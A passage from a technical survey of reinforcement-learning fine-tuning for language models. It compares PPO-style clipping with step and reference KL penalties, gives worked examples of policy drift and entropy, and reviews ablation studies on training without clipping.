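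Such weights stop working when the ratios become too uneven, because a few heavily weighted tokens then dominate the gradient. The usual measure of this unevenness is the effective sample size, 1/E[ratio²], which is 1 when all the ratios are equal. In a run with an outdated sampler and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it fell below one half at the eleventh batch. The reweighted run moved away from fresh-sample training from that batch on, and by the thirtieth it was 152 times the usual distance from it. Li and colleagues' method therefore copies the model's current weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below one half.

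## Limits on each update compared with a penalty on total drift

Limits on each update and a penalty on total drift are easiest to compare on a problem small enough to solve exactly. This example has one prompt, a short list of possible responses with known rewards, and a policy that can assign any probabilities to those responses. The trainer solves each update exactly, so sampling error and the limits of a neural network don't affect the comparison.

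### Repeated steps add up

Let each update maximise

E_π[r] − η · KL(π ‖ π_k)

where π_k is the policy after k updates and η is now the strength of the penalty on each step. A larger η means smaller steps. This is MDPO's objective with η in place of 1/t_k. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that PPO's KL-penalised objective amounts to the same mirror-descent step when the KL runs in this direction. As with MDPO, the solution is

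π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y) · exp(r(y)/η)

Advantages would give the same result as rewards, because a constant subtracted from every reward cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The exponential factors multiply, so after K updates

π_K(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(K · r(y)/η)

The ideal policy under a reference KL penalty is π_ref · exp(r/β), rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. If training starts from the reference model, K updates produce the same policy as a reference KL penalty with β = η/K. Each further update therefore weakens the equivalent penalty.

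Suppose three responses have starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and η = 10.

| Updates | Equivalent β | Probabilities | Average reward | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 nats |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.0001, 0.01, 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.55 nats |

Each update is small. The KL divergence per step never exceeds 0.004 nats, and every probability ratio stays between 0.81 and 1.14, so a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 would not drop any gradients. Yet the policy ends up putting almost all its probability on one response.

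Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) bound the shortfall in average reward after K exact updates in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. For a single prompt, the bound is η/K times log(1/p), where p is the starting probability of the best response. In the example, the bound after 50 updates is 0.32, and the true shortfall is 0.01.

Shrinking the steps over time does not necessarily cap the total drift. When η varies, the equivalent β is one divided by the sum of the 1/η values. MDPO's step size, 1/η, falls linearly from 1 to 0, so over K updates it sums to about K/2, and the equivalent β is about 2/K. A run scheduled for twice as many updates therefore has about half the equivalent β.

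### Adding a reference KL penalty

Now let each update include both penalties:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − η · KL(π ‖ π_k)

Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

(η + β) · log π_{k+1} = r + β log π_ref + η log π_k + constant

The ideal policy π* satisfies β log π* = r + β log π_ref + constant, so

log π_{k+1} = (η log π_k + β log π*) / (η + β) + constant

The new policy is a weighted average, in log-probabilities, of the current policy and π*. If the current policy is already π*, the update leaves it unchanged for any η. Otherwise, for any two responses, each update multiplies the gap between their log-odds under the policy and their log-odds under π* by η/(η + β).

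With η = 10, half the gap closes in about 7 updates when β = 1 and about 690 when β = 0.01. The next table gives the probability of the best response in the same three-response problem.

| Reference KL penalty | After 10 updates | After 50 updates | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.529 | 0.990 | 1 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.527 | 0.989 | Almost 1 |
| β = 1 | 0.393 | 0.526 | 0.529 |

A run that starts at the reference model and stops after K updates lands on the policy that would be ideal for a larger coefficient:

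β_effective = β / (1 − (η/(η + β))^K)

At β = 0.01 and 50 updates, this comes to 0.205, compared with 0.2 without a reference penalty. Almost all of the restraint therefore comes from stopping after 50 updates. Two short runs, one with β = 0.01 and one with β = 0, would look almost the same, regardless of the penalty's effect in a longer run.

In PPO for language models, the penalty is usually part of a reward that stays fixed for the whole batch. An exact update then multiplies the gap by 1 − β/η instead, which is almost the same factor when β is much smaller than η. At β = η, the policy reaches π* in one update. When β is between η and 2η, the policy overshoots π* but still converges to it. When β is above 2η, each overshoot is larger than the last.

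*An analysis of Mirror-Descent Soft Actor-Critic* (2026) finds the same kind of interpolation for an algorithm that rewards entropy, which is equivalent to penalising KL divergence from a uniform reference. The interpolation is also complete when the step size is the inverse of the regularisation strength. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) instead applies the pull toward the reference policy by starting each update from a mixture of the current and reference policies, with weights that correspond to 1 − β/η and β/η.

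All of this assumes that the reference stays fixed. If the trainer periodically replaces it with the current policy, the penalty limits only the drift since the last replacement. After N rounds of training the policy to the optimum π* and making that the new reference, the policy is π_0 · exp(N · r/β), rescaled. Ten such rounds at β = 1 therefore produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues update their reference periodically so that the policy can move well away from the initial checkpoint.

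### How far small steps can go

Under TRPO's quadratic approximation, the KL divergence between nearby policies grows with the square of the distance between them. If K steps each have a KL of δ and all point the same way, the total distance is K times that of one step, so the drift, measured as KL from the starting policy, is K²δ. If the steps are perpendicular to each other under the Fisher matrix, the drift is only Kδ.

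For 1,000 steps of 0.0001 nats each, these formulas give 100 nats and 0.1 nats. A limit on the KL of each step allows both runs, and it would also allow a run whose steps cancelled out completely and left no drift.

Even a slight tendency for steps to move in the same direction greatly increases the drift. If the average cosine similarity between steps is c, the drift is Kδ + K(K − 1)cδ. With c = 0.01, the 1,000 steps produce about 1.1 nats of drift, eleven times as much as unrelated steps would.

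The quadratic approximation fails at large distances. In the three-response example, it predicts 0.31 nats after 10 updates, close to the true 0.32, but 7.8 nats after 50, when the true figure is 1.55. Drift in that problem cannot exceed log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats, the divergence of a policy that always gives the third response. Drift can be much larger for a 500-token response, since 100 nats is only 0.2 nats per token.

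A reference KL penalty limits total drift if rewards are bounded and training leaves the penalised objective at least as high as it was for the reference model. Under these conditions, β times the drift cannot exceed the gain in average reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, drift is therefore at most 1/β, which is 1 nat at β = 1 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. This limit doesn't depend on the number of updates, but with a small β it may be too high to matter.

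### What each restraint reacts to

The two methods differ most clearly when the reward stops favouring any response. Under GRPO, this happens whenever every response in a group is correct, because all the advantages are then zero. A policy with only an update limit stays where it is, while one with a reference KL penalty moves back towards the reference model.

In the three-response example, 50 updates without a reference penalty bring the odds of the best response over the worst to about 8,800 to 1. If the rewards then became equal and the trainer added a reference penalty with β = 1, seven more updates would cut the odds to about 68 to 1. The penalty can undo useful learning as easily as harmful drift.

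Doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving β. With doubled rewards, a policy under a fixed step penalty reaches a given drift in half as many updates, while TRPO's steps stay the same length. Clipping uses thresholds that don't depend on the size of the advantages, but it only partly removes the dependence on reward scale because the gradients inside the clip range still vary with that size. Adam's rescaling removes most of the remaining dependence.

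GRPO's normalisation complicates the choice of β because it divides rewards, but not the KL term, by the group's standard deviation σ. The penalty on a given prompt therefore has an effective weight of β · σ relative to the raw reward. For right-or-wrong rewards, σ is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.1 at 99%, so the penalty is about a fifth as strong on a prompt that the policy almost always solves as on one it solves half the time.

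Clipping and a reference KL penalty also differ in how they treat tokens missing from a batch. Suppose an update to shared parameters raises the probability of an unsampled token from 0.01 to 0.10. Clipping doesn't limit this rise because the batch contains no ratio for the token. At the next snapshot, 0.10 becomes the old probability, so if the token is then sampled, its ratio starts at 1. A reference KL penalty is usually computed from sampled tokens too, so it doesn't reflect the rise at first. But once the token is sampled, its penalty is β · log(0.10/0.01), or β · log 10, because the reference model's probability is still 0.01.

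Computing the KL over the whole vocabulary would detect the change in a token's probability in any context in the batch, even if the token was not sampled. Neither approach covers contexts that the policy no longer visits.

### Where real training departs from the exact updates

A network cannot multiply each response's probability by a chosen factor, because its responses share parameters. Even with a separate logit for every response, the exact update would change a response's logit by r/η, whereas an ordinary gradient step would change it in proportion to p · (r − r̄), where p is the response's probability, r is its reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. The logit of a rare response therefore rises slowly under ordinary gradient steps, even when its reward is high.

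Exact updates preserve the relative odds of responses with equal rewards indefinitely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that GRPO's expected gradient instead shifts probability toward whichever correct response was already most likely, until that response crowds out the others. Stopping such a run early would not give the ideal policy for any β, because the ideal policy keeps the original odds among responses with equal rewards.

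More gradient steps per batch bring the policy closer to the exact update, but the remaining errors can compound. Huang and colleagues prove that approximate updates converge at the same rate as exact ones, up to a small change in the bound, if each is close enough to its target. For 50 updates and a best response that starts at probability 0.2, their condition allows an error of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ nats per update. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real runs may tolerate far more error.

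Sampling is another source of error. The exact update uses the reward of every possible response, but a response with a probability of 0.001 appears in only about 1.6% of groups of 16 samples. When it is absent, its reward can't inform the update, and its probability may fall as the sampled responses become more likely.

The direction of the KL matters less when steps are small. TRPO and PPO's adaptive penalty use KL(π_old ‖ π), which does not give the exponential formula. However, *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* treats PPO with either KL direction as approximately equivalent to mirror descent.

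Clipping departs further from the exact formula because it has no parameter equivalent to η. Its objective can have many maximisers, as in the two-token example from the EPIC paper, so ε alone does not determine where an update ends. The learning rate, optimiser and batch reuse also affect how far the policy moves. The policy may still drift very little in a short run with clipping, but the clip range and number of iterations are not enough to calculate the matching β.

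### Clipping in the small-step limit

Rad and colleagues analyse what happens to GRPO as its steps become very small. They treat each prompt as a choice among a few kinds of solution, some correct and some incorrect, and track p, the total probability of the incorrect ones. The checker may make mistakes. Its quality is

J = (share of correct answers it accepts) − (share of incorrect answers it accepts)

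so J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that guesses and negative for one that misleads. (Here J stands for the checker's quality, not the training objective.) Without a reference KL penalty, p falls towards 0 if J is positive and rises towards 1 if J is negative.

Clipping doesn't appear in the leading term of the equation for p. With a learning rate α, one update changes the policy by order α, so the probability ratio also differs from 1 by order α. The correction for old samples changes the expected update only at order α². Once α is small enough relative to ε, no ratio leaves the clip range, so clipping has no effect.

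This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions of small steps and fresh samples. It does not cover training with heavy batch reuse, where probability ratios leave the clip range and clipping has large effects.

A reference KL penalty changes the leading term itself. It adds

−β · p(1 − p) · [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p_ref/(1 − p_ref))]

to the rate of change of p, where p_ref is the reference model's probability of an incorrect solution. This term pushes p towards p_ref, so p settles at an intermediate value instead of going to 0 or 1.

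To see how strong the effect is, suppose there is one correct and one incorrect answer, and the reference model chooses each half the time. One checker accepts 60% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones (J = 0.2), and the other accepts 40% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones (J = −0.2). The table shows the probability of an incorrect answer once the policy settles, found by solving the equation for each checker.

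| β divided by the learning rate | Informative checker, J = 0.2 | Misleading checker, J = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The penalty limits the damage from a misleading checker and the benefit of an informative one by the same amount. The penalty never makes the policy better than the reference model when J is negative.

The exact values in the table depend on a modelling choice. Rad and colleagues use an ordinary gradient for the reward but a natural gradient for the penalty, which makes the penalty relatively stronger near 0 and 1. Using ordinary gradients for both would move the values closer to 0 and 1, though with these noisy checkers the policy would still settle before reaching either.

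Their experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python problems for 1,410 gradient steps, using GRPO with clipping and no reference KL penalty. Accuracy started at about 12.8%. It rose to 20.8% with a perfect checker, ended at 13.4% when J was 0, and fell to 0.16% when J was −0.1.

Even with clipping, a slightly misleading reward evidently destroyed almost all of the model's ability on this task. Rad and colleagues note that overlong responses automatically scored zero, which may have made the effective J worse than −0.1. They did not test a reference KL penalty, so only the theory supports their claim that it prevents complete collapse.

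### A penalty that follows the policy

Huang and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about the reference KL penalty. They ask whether training keeps the best responses likely enough to sample. Their measure, coverage, is the expected number of samples needed to see an optimal response, averaged over prompts. For each prompt, this number is 1/p, where p is the policy's probability of giving an optimal response.

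An ordinary gradient step can make the best response less likely even when it increases the average reward. Suppose a model starts with probabilities of 0.10, 0.75 and 0.15 for three responses, whose rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1. One gradient step on separate logits, with a learning rate of 1, changes the probabilities to approximately 0.09, 0.76 and 0.148. The second response gains probability from both of the others because it is nearly as good as the third and far more common. An exact proximal update would never reduce the probability of the best response.

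A reference KL penalty has no effect on this first step, because its gradient is zero at the reference model. Huang and colleagues prove that it can fail later too. They construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six samples to find an optimal response. Before the policy's average reward comes within a small margin m of the maximum, it passes through a stage where finding one takes a number of samples exponential in 1/√m. Progress almost stops at that stage, because the policy rarely produces the response it needs to learn from.

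The policy can get that close to the maximum reward only if the coefficient β is of order m or smaller. But a penalty that weak has little effect until the best response has already become extremely rare. The proof uses exact gradients and separate logits, so neither sampling noise nor shared parameters causes the problem.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues analyse a strong KL penalty towards the latest policy, with the reference reset after each round of updates. Each round improves the policy only modestly, but the improvements accumulate across resets. If every round comes close enough to its exact target, then on most prompts the policy stays at least half as likely as the starting model to give an optimal response.

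For simplified policies that adjust the weights on a fixed set of features, this penalty works without clipping. The number of gradient steps grows as 1/m³, up to logarithmic factors, instead of exponentially. The penalty also bounds the probability ratio of a whole response, but only by e⁸, or about 3,000, so the guarantee does not require ratios to stay near 1.

For more general policies, Huang and colleagues' guarantee uses both the step penalty and clipping. The penalty sets each round's target. Clipping caps how much any one sample's reward can count, so the batch size needed does not depend on how extreme the ratios become. They choose the narrowest clip range that is guaranteed to leave the target unclipped. In the three-response example, where the rewards span 2 and η = 10, that range would be about 0.82 to 1.22, close to PPO's usual range. A stronger step penalty brings the target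 closer to the old policy, so the clip range is narrower.

This second guarantee covers only the number of samples and assumes that the trainer can find a near-optimal solution in every round. Clipping may make that harder because its objective has kinks at the thresholds. Both guarantees also treat each response as a single action, whereas PPO and GRPO usually clip token by token.

The models in the Kimi series were trained with a loss that contains such a penalty implicitly. In the notation used here, it is

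( η · log[π(y | x)/π_k(y | x)] − (r(x, y) − r̄(x)) )²

where r̄(x) is the average reward for the prompt. The loss is lowest when a response's log-probability has changed by its advantage divided by η, almost exactly the proximal update. Unlike clipping, it pulls the policy back if the change is too large. Replacing π_k with the starting model would turn the same formula into a penalty on total drift. An online version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of responses, keeps the starting model in this position, and Huang and colleagues therefore expect it to be prone to the same loss of coverage.

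Their measure of success is the reward used in training, so the "optimal" responses are the ones that reward scores highest. If the reward is a flawed proxy for what people want, these may include responses people would not want, and preserving coverage keeps them easy to find. Resetting the reference then helps the policy reach them, and only the length of the run limits how far the policy drifts from the starting model.

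## What happens to performance and stability when clipping is removed

The PPO paper contains the earliest test of PPO without clipping. Schulman and colleagues compared clipping and step KL penalties on seven simulated robot tasks, and they also tested an objective with no limit on policy change, just the probability ratio times the advantage. They ran each setting three times per task for a million time steps. The scores are average rewards over the last 100 episodes, on the same scale as before (0 for a random policy, 1 for the best result).

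| Limit on the update | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive step KL penalty | Target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive step KL penalty | Target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive step KL penalty | Target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed step KL penalty | Coefficient 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Fixed step KL penalty | Coefficient 1 | 0.71 |
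| Fixed step KL penalty | Coefficient 3 | 0.72 |
| Fixed step KL penalty | Coefficient 10 | 0.69 |

Limiting policy change at all mattered much more than the choice of limit. The worst of the ten settings with a limit scored 1.01 higher than the setting without one, while the ten scores differed by at most 0.20. Clipping's lead over the KL penalties depended on ε. With ε = 0.3, it scored about the same as a typical KL penalty.

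The negative average, −0.39 over seven tasks, comes from one task, HalfCheetah, where the unlimited version ended up far worse than a random policy. The seven scores add up to −2.73, so if the other six tasks had each scored 0.82, the best clipped average, HalfCheetah would have scored −7.65. The average therefore can't show whether removing the limit did much harm on the other six.

Schulman and colleagues tuned only ε, the penalty coefficient and the KL target. The version without clipping or a penalty has none of these settings, so they ran it with a learning rate they had not tuned for it. They also tried taking repeated steps on the plain policy gradient objective, which has no probability ratio, clipping or penalty, and it performed similarly or worse.

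### Retuning the unclipped version

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tuned PPO without clipping as a separate method. They mainly studied nine extras in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely mentions or leaves out. These include rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations and lowering the learning rate during training.

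Engstrom and colleagues tested PPO-M, a stripped-down version of PPO that clips but uses none of the extras. They also tested PPO-NoClip, which can use the extras but sets ε to 10³², which switches clipping off. They chose the settings by grid search and trained at least 80 agents for each estimate. The table gives average rewards with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
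|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 (3,157–3,426) | 2,513 (2,391–2,632) | 806 (785–827) |
| PPO-NoClip | 2,867 (2,701–3,024) | 2,371 (2,316–2,424) | 831 (798–869) |
| PPO-M | 2,735 (2,602–2,866) | 2,142 (2,008–2,279) | 674 (656–695) |

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that PPO doesn't need clipping to perform well, and they describe the difference between PPO and PPO-NoClip as small. That is fair for Hopper and Humanoid, where the intervals overlap, but on Walker2d they don't, and the unclipped version's reward was 13% lower. On all three tasks, removing the extras still reduced reward more than removing clipping did.

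The comparison somewhat favored PPO-NoClip because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of extras but used the standard combination for PPO. They acknowledge that more tuning might have improved PPO too.

The search also settled on much lower learning rates for the unclipped version.

| Task | PPO | PPO-M | PPO-NoClip | PPO's rate divided by PPO-NoClip's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
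| Walker2d | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.0000725 | 5.5 |
| Hopper | 0.0003 | 0.00017 | 0.00006 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 0.00015 | 0.00009 | 0.00002 | 7.5 |

Smaller steps plausibly limited policy change in place of clipping, though the paper doesn't draw this inference. Take the earlier example of two equally likely actions, where each update raised the log-odds of the better one by 0.1. Without clipping, 16 updates took its probability from 0.50 to 0.83. With steps a fifth as large, 16 updates would take it only to 0.58. Both actions' probability ratios would still be between 0.8 and 1.2, so clipping would have no effect.

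PPO-M, which clips but lacks the extras, also did best at a lower learning rate than PPO, so clipping can't account for the whole difference in learning rate between PPO and PPO-NoClip. But PPO-M's rate was still 1.4 to 4.5 times PPO-NoClip's. The PPO-NoClip runs also used gradient-norm clipping, which the PPO and PPO-M runs did not.

Measurements on Humanoid suggest that clipping was not the main control on step size even when it was on. The largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the clip range under PPO and PPO-M, yet the mean step KL stayed under control compared with TRPO's limit of 0.07. Results were similar on data the agents had not trained on. PPO and PPO-M use the same clipped objective, but the step KL kept rising under PPO-M, while under PPO it peaked halfway through training and then fell. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the optimiser's setup matters more here than the objective.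 Their plots leave out PPO-NoClip, so whether its steps were as small remains untested.

### Preference training with short responses

Ahmadian and colleagues switched off PPO's clipping for both the policy and the critic in RLHF, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and Anthropic's dialogue data. They then removed the probability ratio as well, which left a plain policy gradient. Neither change meaningfully harmed the reward curve, and if anything, removing clipping helped slightly. When clipping was on, it affected less than 5% of the loss on average in all their combinations of model and dataset.

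They attribute this to how the policy is initialized. A robot policy starts as a random network, but a language model that has had supervised training already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. They argue that large, destructive updates are therefore rare and that the policy changes slowly from one batch to the next.

In the paper's main comparison, plain policy gradient also beat PPO when GPT-4 judged their answers against reference responses. On dialogue with the Llama model, it won 52.3% of the time and PPO won 32.0%. On summarisation, the win rates were 70.4% and 67.6%. The dialogue gap seems too large to come mainly from clipping, because the reward curve changed little in the ablation. Plain policy gradient also uses the observed rewards without mixing in the critic's predictions, and in a separate experiment PPO's reward fell as it relied more on the critic.

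This was a mild test of unclipped training. On the dialogue data, responses averaged 17 tokens with PPO and 39 with plain policy gradient, so changes had little text to accumulate over. The reward also included a reference KL penalty, with and without clipping.

### Reasoning training without a reference penalty

The results are less favourable to unclipped training in RLVR. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They used GRPO with two updates per batch and no reference KL penalty.

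Each token contributes M · w · A · ∇log π to the update, where the mask M does the clipping, the weight w corrects for old samples, and A is the advantage. Zhang and colleagues removed one factor at a time. Removing the mask while keeping w made training markedly unstable within 300 steps, even though the samples were never more than one update old. Setting w to 1 while keeping the mask had almost no effect on stability and made learning only marginally worse.

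The asymmetry makes sense given the sizes of the weights. Most tokens that pass the mask have weights between 0.8 and 1.2, so replacing the weight with 1 changes little. Without the mask, training keeps raising the probability of a positive-advantage token whose ratio has reached 5, with five times the token's original weight. In the Qwen Pilot Team's noise experiments, training also tolerated errors in the weight better than errors in the mask.

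Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, was an exception. Removing its clipping caused no instability within 300 steps, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to smaller updates from each sample. With right-or-wrong rewards and eight responses per prompt, a single correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO and 0.875 under Dr. GRPO. An optimiser such as Adam would cancel much of a uniform reduction, but this reduction is greatest for the most lopsided groups, so they have less influence on Dr. GRPO's updates. Under GRPO, the single correct answer has 2.65 times the advantage of a correct answer in an evenly split group, compared with 1.75 times under Dr. GRPO.

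Zhang and colleagues also tested an objective modelled on GPG, a simplified policy gradient method that uses neither the probability ratio nor clipping. Training collapsed unless they added a strong enough KL penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues' plain policy gradient also omitted the ratio and clipping, but it included a reference-model KL penalty, which may be why it remained stable.

### Collapse when clipping is on but inactive

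Zhang and colleagues then reduced GRPO to one update per batch, so clipping never took effect even though it was still enabled. The reward rose and later collapsed, while the KL divergence from the reference model grew large. Adding a small reference KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

GRPO with two updates per batch remained stable in the same comparison, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that active clipping kept it stable. The run lengths weaken this argument. The one-update runs lasted 800 steps because the collapse came late. The two-update runs were shorter and might also have collapsed if they had continued.

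The paper's own method, likelihood-gated policy optimization (LGPO), is a better control because it ran for the same 800 steps with one update per batch and remained stable. LGPO doesn't use the old policy. It drops a response if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is above about 0.86, so the model isn't trained further on text it is already very likely to write.

The experiment shows that a rule other than ratio clipping can prevent this collapse, but the theoretical argument for the gate doesn't explain why it works. The argument is that changing a token's probability p by a small amount δ produces a KL divergence of at least about δ²/(2p(1 − p)). Raising a probability by 0.01 produces about 0.0002 nats at p = 0.5 and 0.0026 nats at p = 0.98. But a gradient step doesn't change every probability by the same amount. For the one-parameter policy in the TRPO example, a fixed change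 in the logit moves the probability least when p is near 0 or 1, and the resulting KL divergence is also smallest there.

LGPO was about as accurate as GRPO where GRPO was stable. With four updates per batch, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 26.0% over four mathematics benchmarks when trained with LGPO and 25.5% with GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0% with LGPO and 33.0% with GRPO, although LGPO was three points worse on OlympiadBench, one of the larger benchmarks.

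### A run that improved before its gradients exploded

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report a more severe failure in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They used GRPO without clipping or a reference KL penalty to train R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model already trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs. Its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at about step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy fell sharply.

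Each response in this run received a random reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the early gain can't have come from information about which answers were right. The run shows that unclipped updates can become unstable, but it is a single example, and an informative reward might have changed when the collapse came or prevented it. With clipping on, the same model improved without a reported collapse.

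Chen and colleagues associate such collapses with stronger models and longer responses. They let this model write up to 8,192 tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has a context window of about 4,000 tokens, did not collapse when clipping was removed under the same kind of reward, and it often performed better than with clipping.

Response length could matter because longer responses give extreme ratios more chances to occur. A group of 16 responses at 8,192 tokens each contains about 131,000 tokens, so a ratio that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would appear in most groups. At 39 tokens each, the length for Ahmadian and colleagues' plain policy gradient, 16 responses contain 624 tokens, and such a ratio would appear in fewer than one group in a hundred.

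### Why the experiments disagree

Unclipped training mostly held up where something else restrained the policy.

| Experiment | Other restraint | Result without clipping | Distance reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues, robots | None reported | Very poor on at least one of seven tasks | None |
| Engstrom and colleagues, robots | Learning rate 5 to 7.5 times lower, gradient-norm clipping | Clearly worse on one of three tasks | Step KL, for other versions |
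| Ahmadian and colleagues, RLHF | Reference KL penalty | Slightly better | Drift, for other algorithms |
| Zhang and colleagues, GRPO on Countdown | None reported | Unstable within 300 steps | Drift, in a different comparison |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama model | None reported | Gained 11 points, then collapsed | None |

Dr. GRPO and Qwen2.5-Math-7B are exceptions to this pattern because they remained stable without clipping or a reference KL penalty. The experiments also differ in model, task and reward, so the table doesn't show the separate effect of each restraint.

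*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that a trainer can enable clipping without it taking effect. This happens with one update per batch, so removing clipping in that case changes nothing. With four updates per batch, Li, Zhou and Lan's model lost all its accuracy without clipping.

The clip fraction alone doesn't predict whether removing clipping is safe. Ahmadian and colleagues could remove it safely when it affected up to 5% of the loss, whereas Chen and colleagues reported a clip fraction usually below 1% for GRPO. Without clipping, the weight of a positive-advantage token has no upper limit, and the DPPO experiments suggested that even a few tokens can seriously harm training.

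Clipping can also fail when lag is high. This happened in the CFPO experiments with repeated passes, and in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) with question-answering agents built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In the second study, GRPO and GSPO both became unstable, with large spikes in KL divergence, although both use clipping. A version of GRPO that shrank the updates most affected by extreme old samples stayed stable. One weakness may be that PPO's mask lets through negative-advantage tokens with high ratios. When Liu and Chen tested their added limits separately, the cap on these tokens made the most difference.

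**Learning rate.** The two robot studies reached opposite conclusions about unclipped PPO. The most obvious difference is that Engstrom and colleagues retuned it. But a low learning rate may only delay problems, as it did in several of Song and colleagues' asynchronous runs.

An ablation that removes clipping can show only that training stayed stable for the length of the run. Chen and colleagues' unclipped Llama run would have looked like a success if they had stopped it at step 100. Zhang and colleagues followed Dr. GRPO without clipping for only 300 steps, and their one-update runs would probably have looked stable at that point too.

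### What the ablations measured about drift

None of these studies reports how far otherwise identical clipped and unclipped runs drifted from the starting model. This hardly matters for the robots, because a random starting policy has no useful behaviour to preserve, but it leaves a gap in the evidence on language models. Ahmadian and colleagues plotted the KL divergence from the reference model, but only to compare RLOO with RAFT, which fine-tunes on the best-scoring samples. Chen and colleagues tracked entropy, which can stay the same while a policy changes a lot.

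Zhang and colleagues plotted drift to compare one update per batch with two, not to compare training with and without clipping. Their one-update policy moved far from the reference model as it collapsed. A policy that has stopped giving sensible answers will be far from its reference whatever went wrong, so the plot can't establish that drift caused the collapse. To measure clipping's effect on drift, a trainer would need pairs of stable runs, with and without clipping, and would have to compare them at the same reward as well as at the same step, since a clipped policy may drift less simply because it has learned less.

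## How clipping changes entropy

Clipping affects both how fast a policy drifts and in which direction. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* that, with ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it loses its gradient, whereas one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. A token above about 0.83 never reaches the upper bound, because its probability would have to exceed 1.

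Rare tokens therefore reach the upper bound easily, while common ones seldom or never do. Over many batches, this can concentrate the policy's probability on tokens that were already likely, which lowers its entropy.

### Which updates raise entropy

Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.90 and ten others 0.01 each, so its entropy is 0.555. The table shows the entropy after one token's probability changes and the rest adjust in proportion.

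| Change | Advantage that pushes this way | New entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common token rises from 0.90 to 0.95 | Positive | 0.314 |
| Rare token rises from 0.01 to 0.02 | Positive | 0.592 |
| Rare token falls from 0.01 to 0.005 | Negative | 0.533 |
| Common token falls from 0.90 to 0.85 | Negative | 0.768 |

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, sort updates into the same four types. They counted tokens as common above a probability of 0.8 and as rare below 0.2. They tested this by changing the updates for a tenth of the tokens of one type at a time, doubling the weight of updates that should raise entropy or dropping those that should lower it. All four interventions left entropy higher than under ordinary GRPO.

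### What each bound removes

PPO discards updates that would push a token's probability ratio further above the upper clipping bound or further below the lower one. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that the affected tokens are usually rare in both cases. The upper bound therefore removes updates that would have raised entropy, and the lower bound removes updates that would have lowered it.

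Random rewards isolate this effect. If a coin flip decides each response's reward, upward and downward pushes are equally likely for every token, so to first order the reward itself doesn't change entropy. Only the clipping terms remain. For a natural-gradient step, they give

change in entropy ≈ c · [P_low · (S_low − H) − P_high · (S_high − H)]

Here P_low and P_high are the probabilities, under the current policy, of picking a token beyond the lower or upper bound. S_low and S_high are the average values of −log π for those tokens, H is the entropy (the average of −log π over all tokens), and c is a positive constant. When the tokens beyond each bound are rarer than average, S_low and S_high are greater than H, so the first term raises entropy and the second lowers it.

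Clipping's effect on entropy depends on how the policy distributes probability across tokens. Park and colleagues assume that one token at each position has nearly all the probability. That token's probability has little room to rise, so the tokens that leave the clip range are the low-probability ones. When they checked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school mathematics, one token had at least 99% probability at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. Hao and colleagues also found that clipping mainly affected low-probability tokens in the first ten steps of GRPO.

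For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the proof requires the dominant token to have a probability of about 98.7%. It therefore excludes the positions where the model spreads probability over several tokens, which contribute most of the entropy. It also covers only the clipping that follows a single update from one sample, with separate logits for every token.

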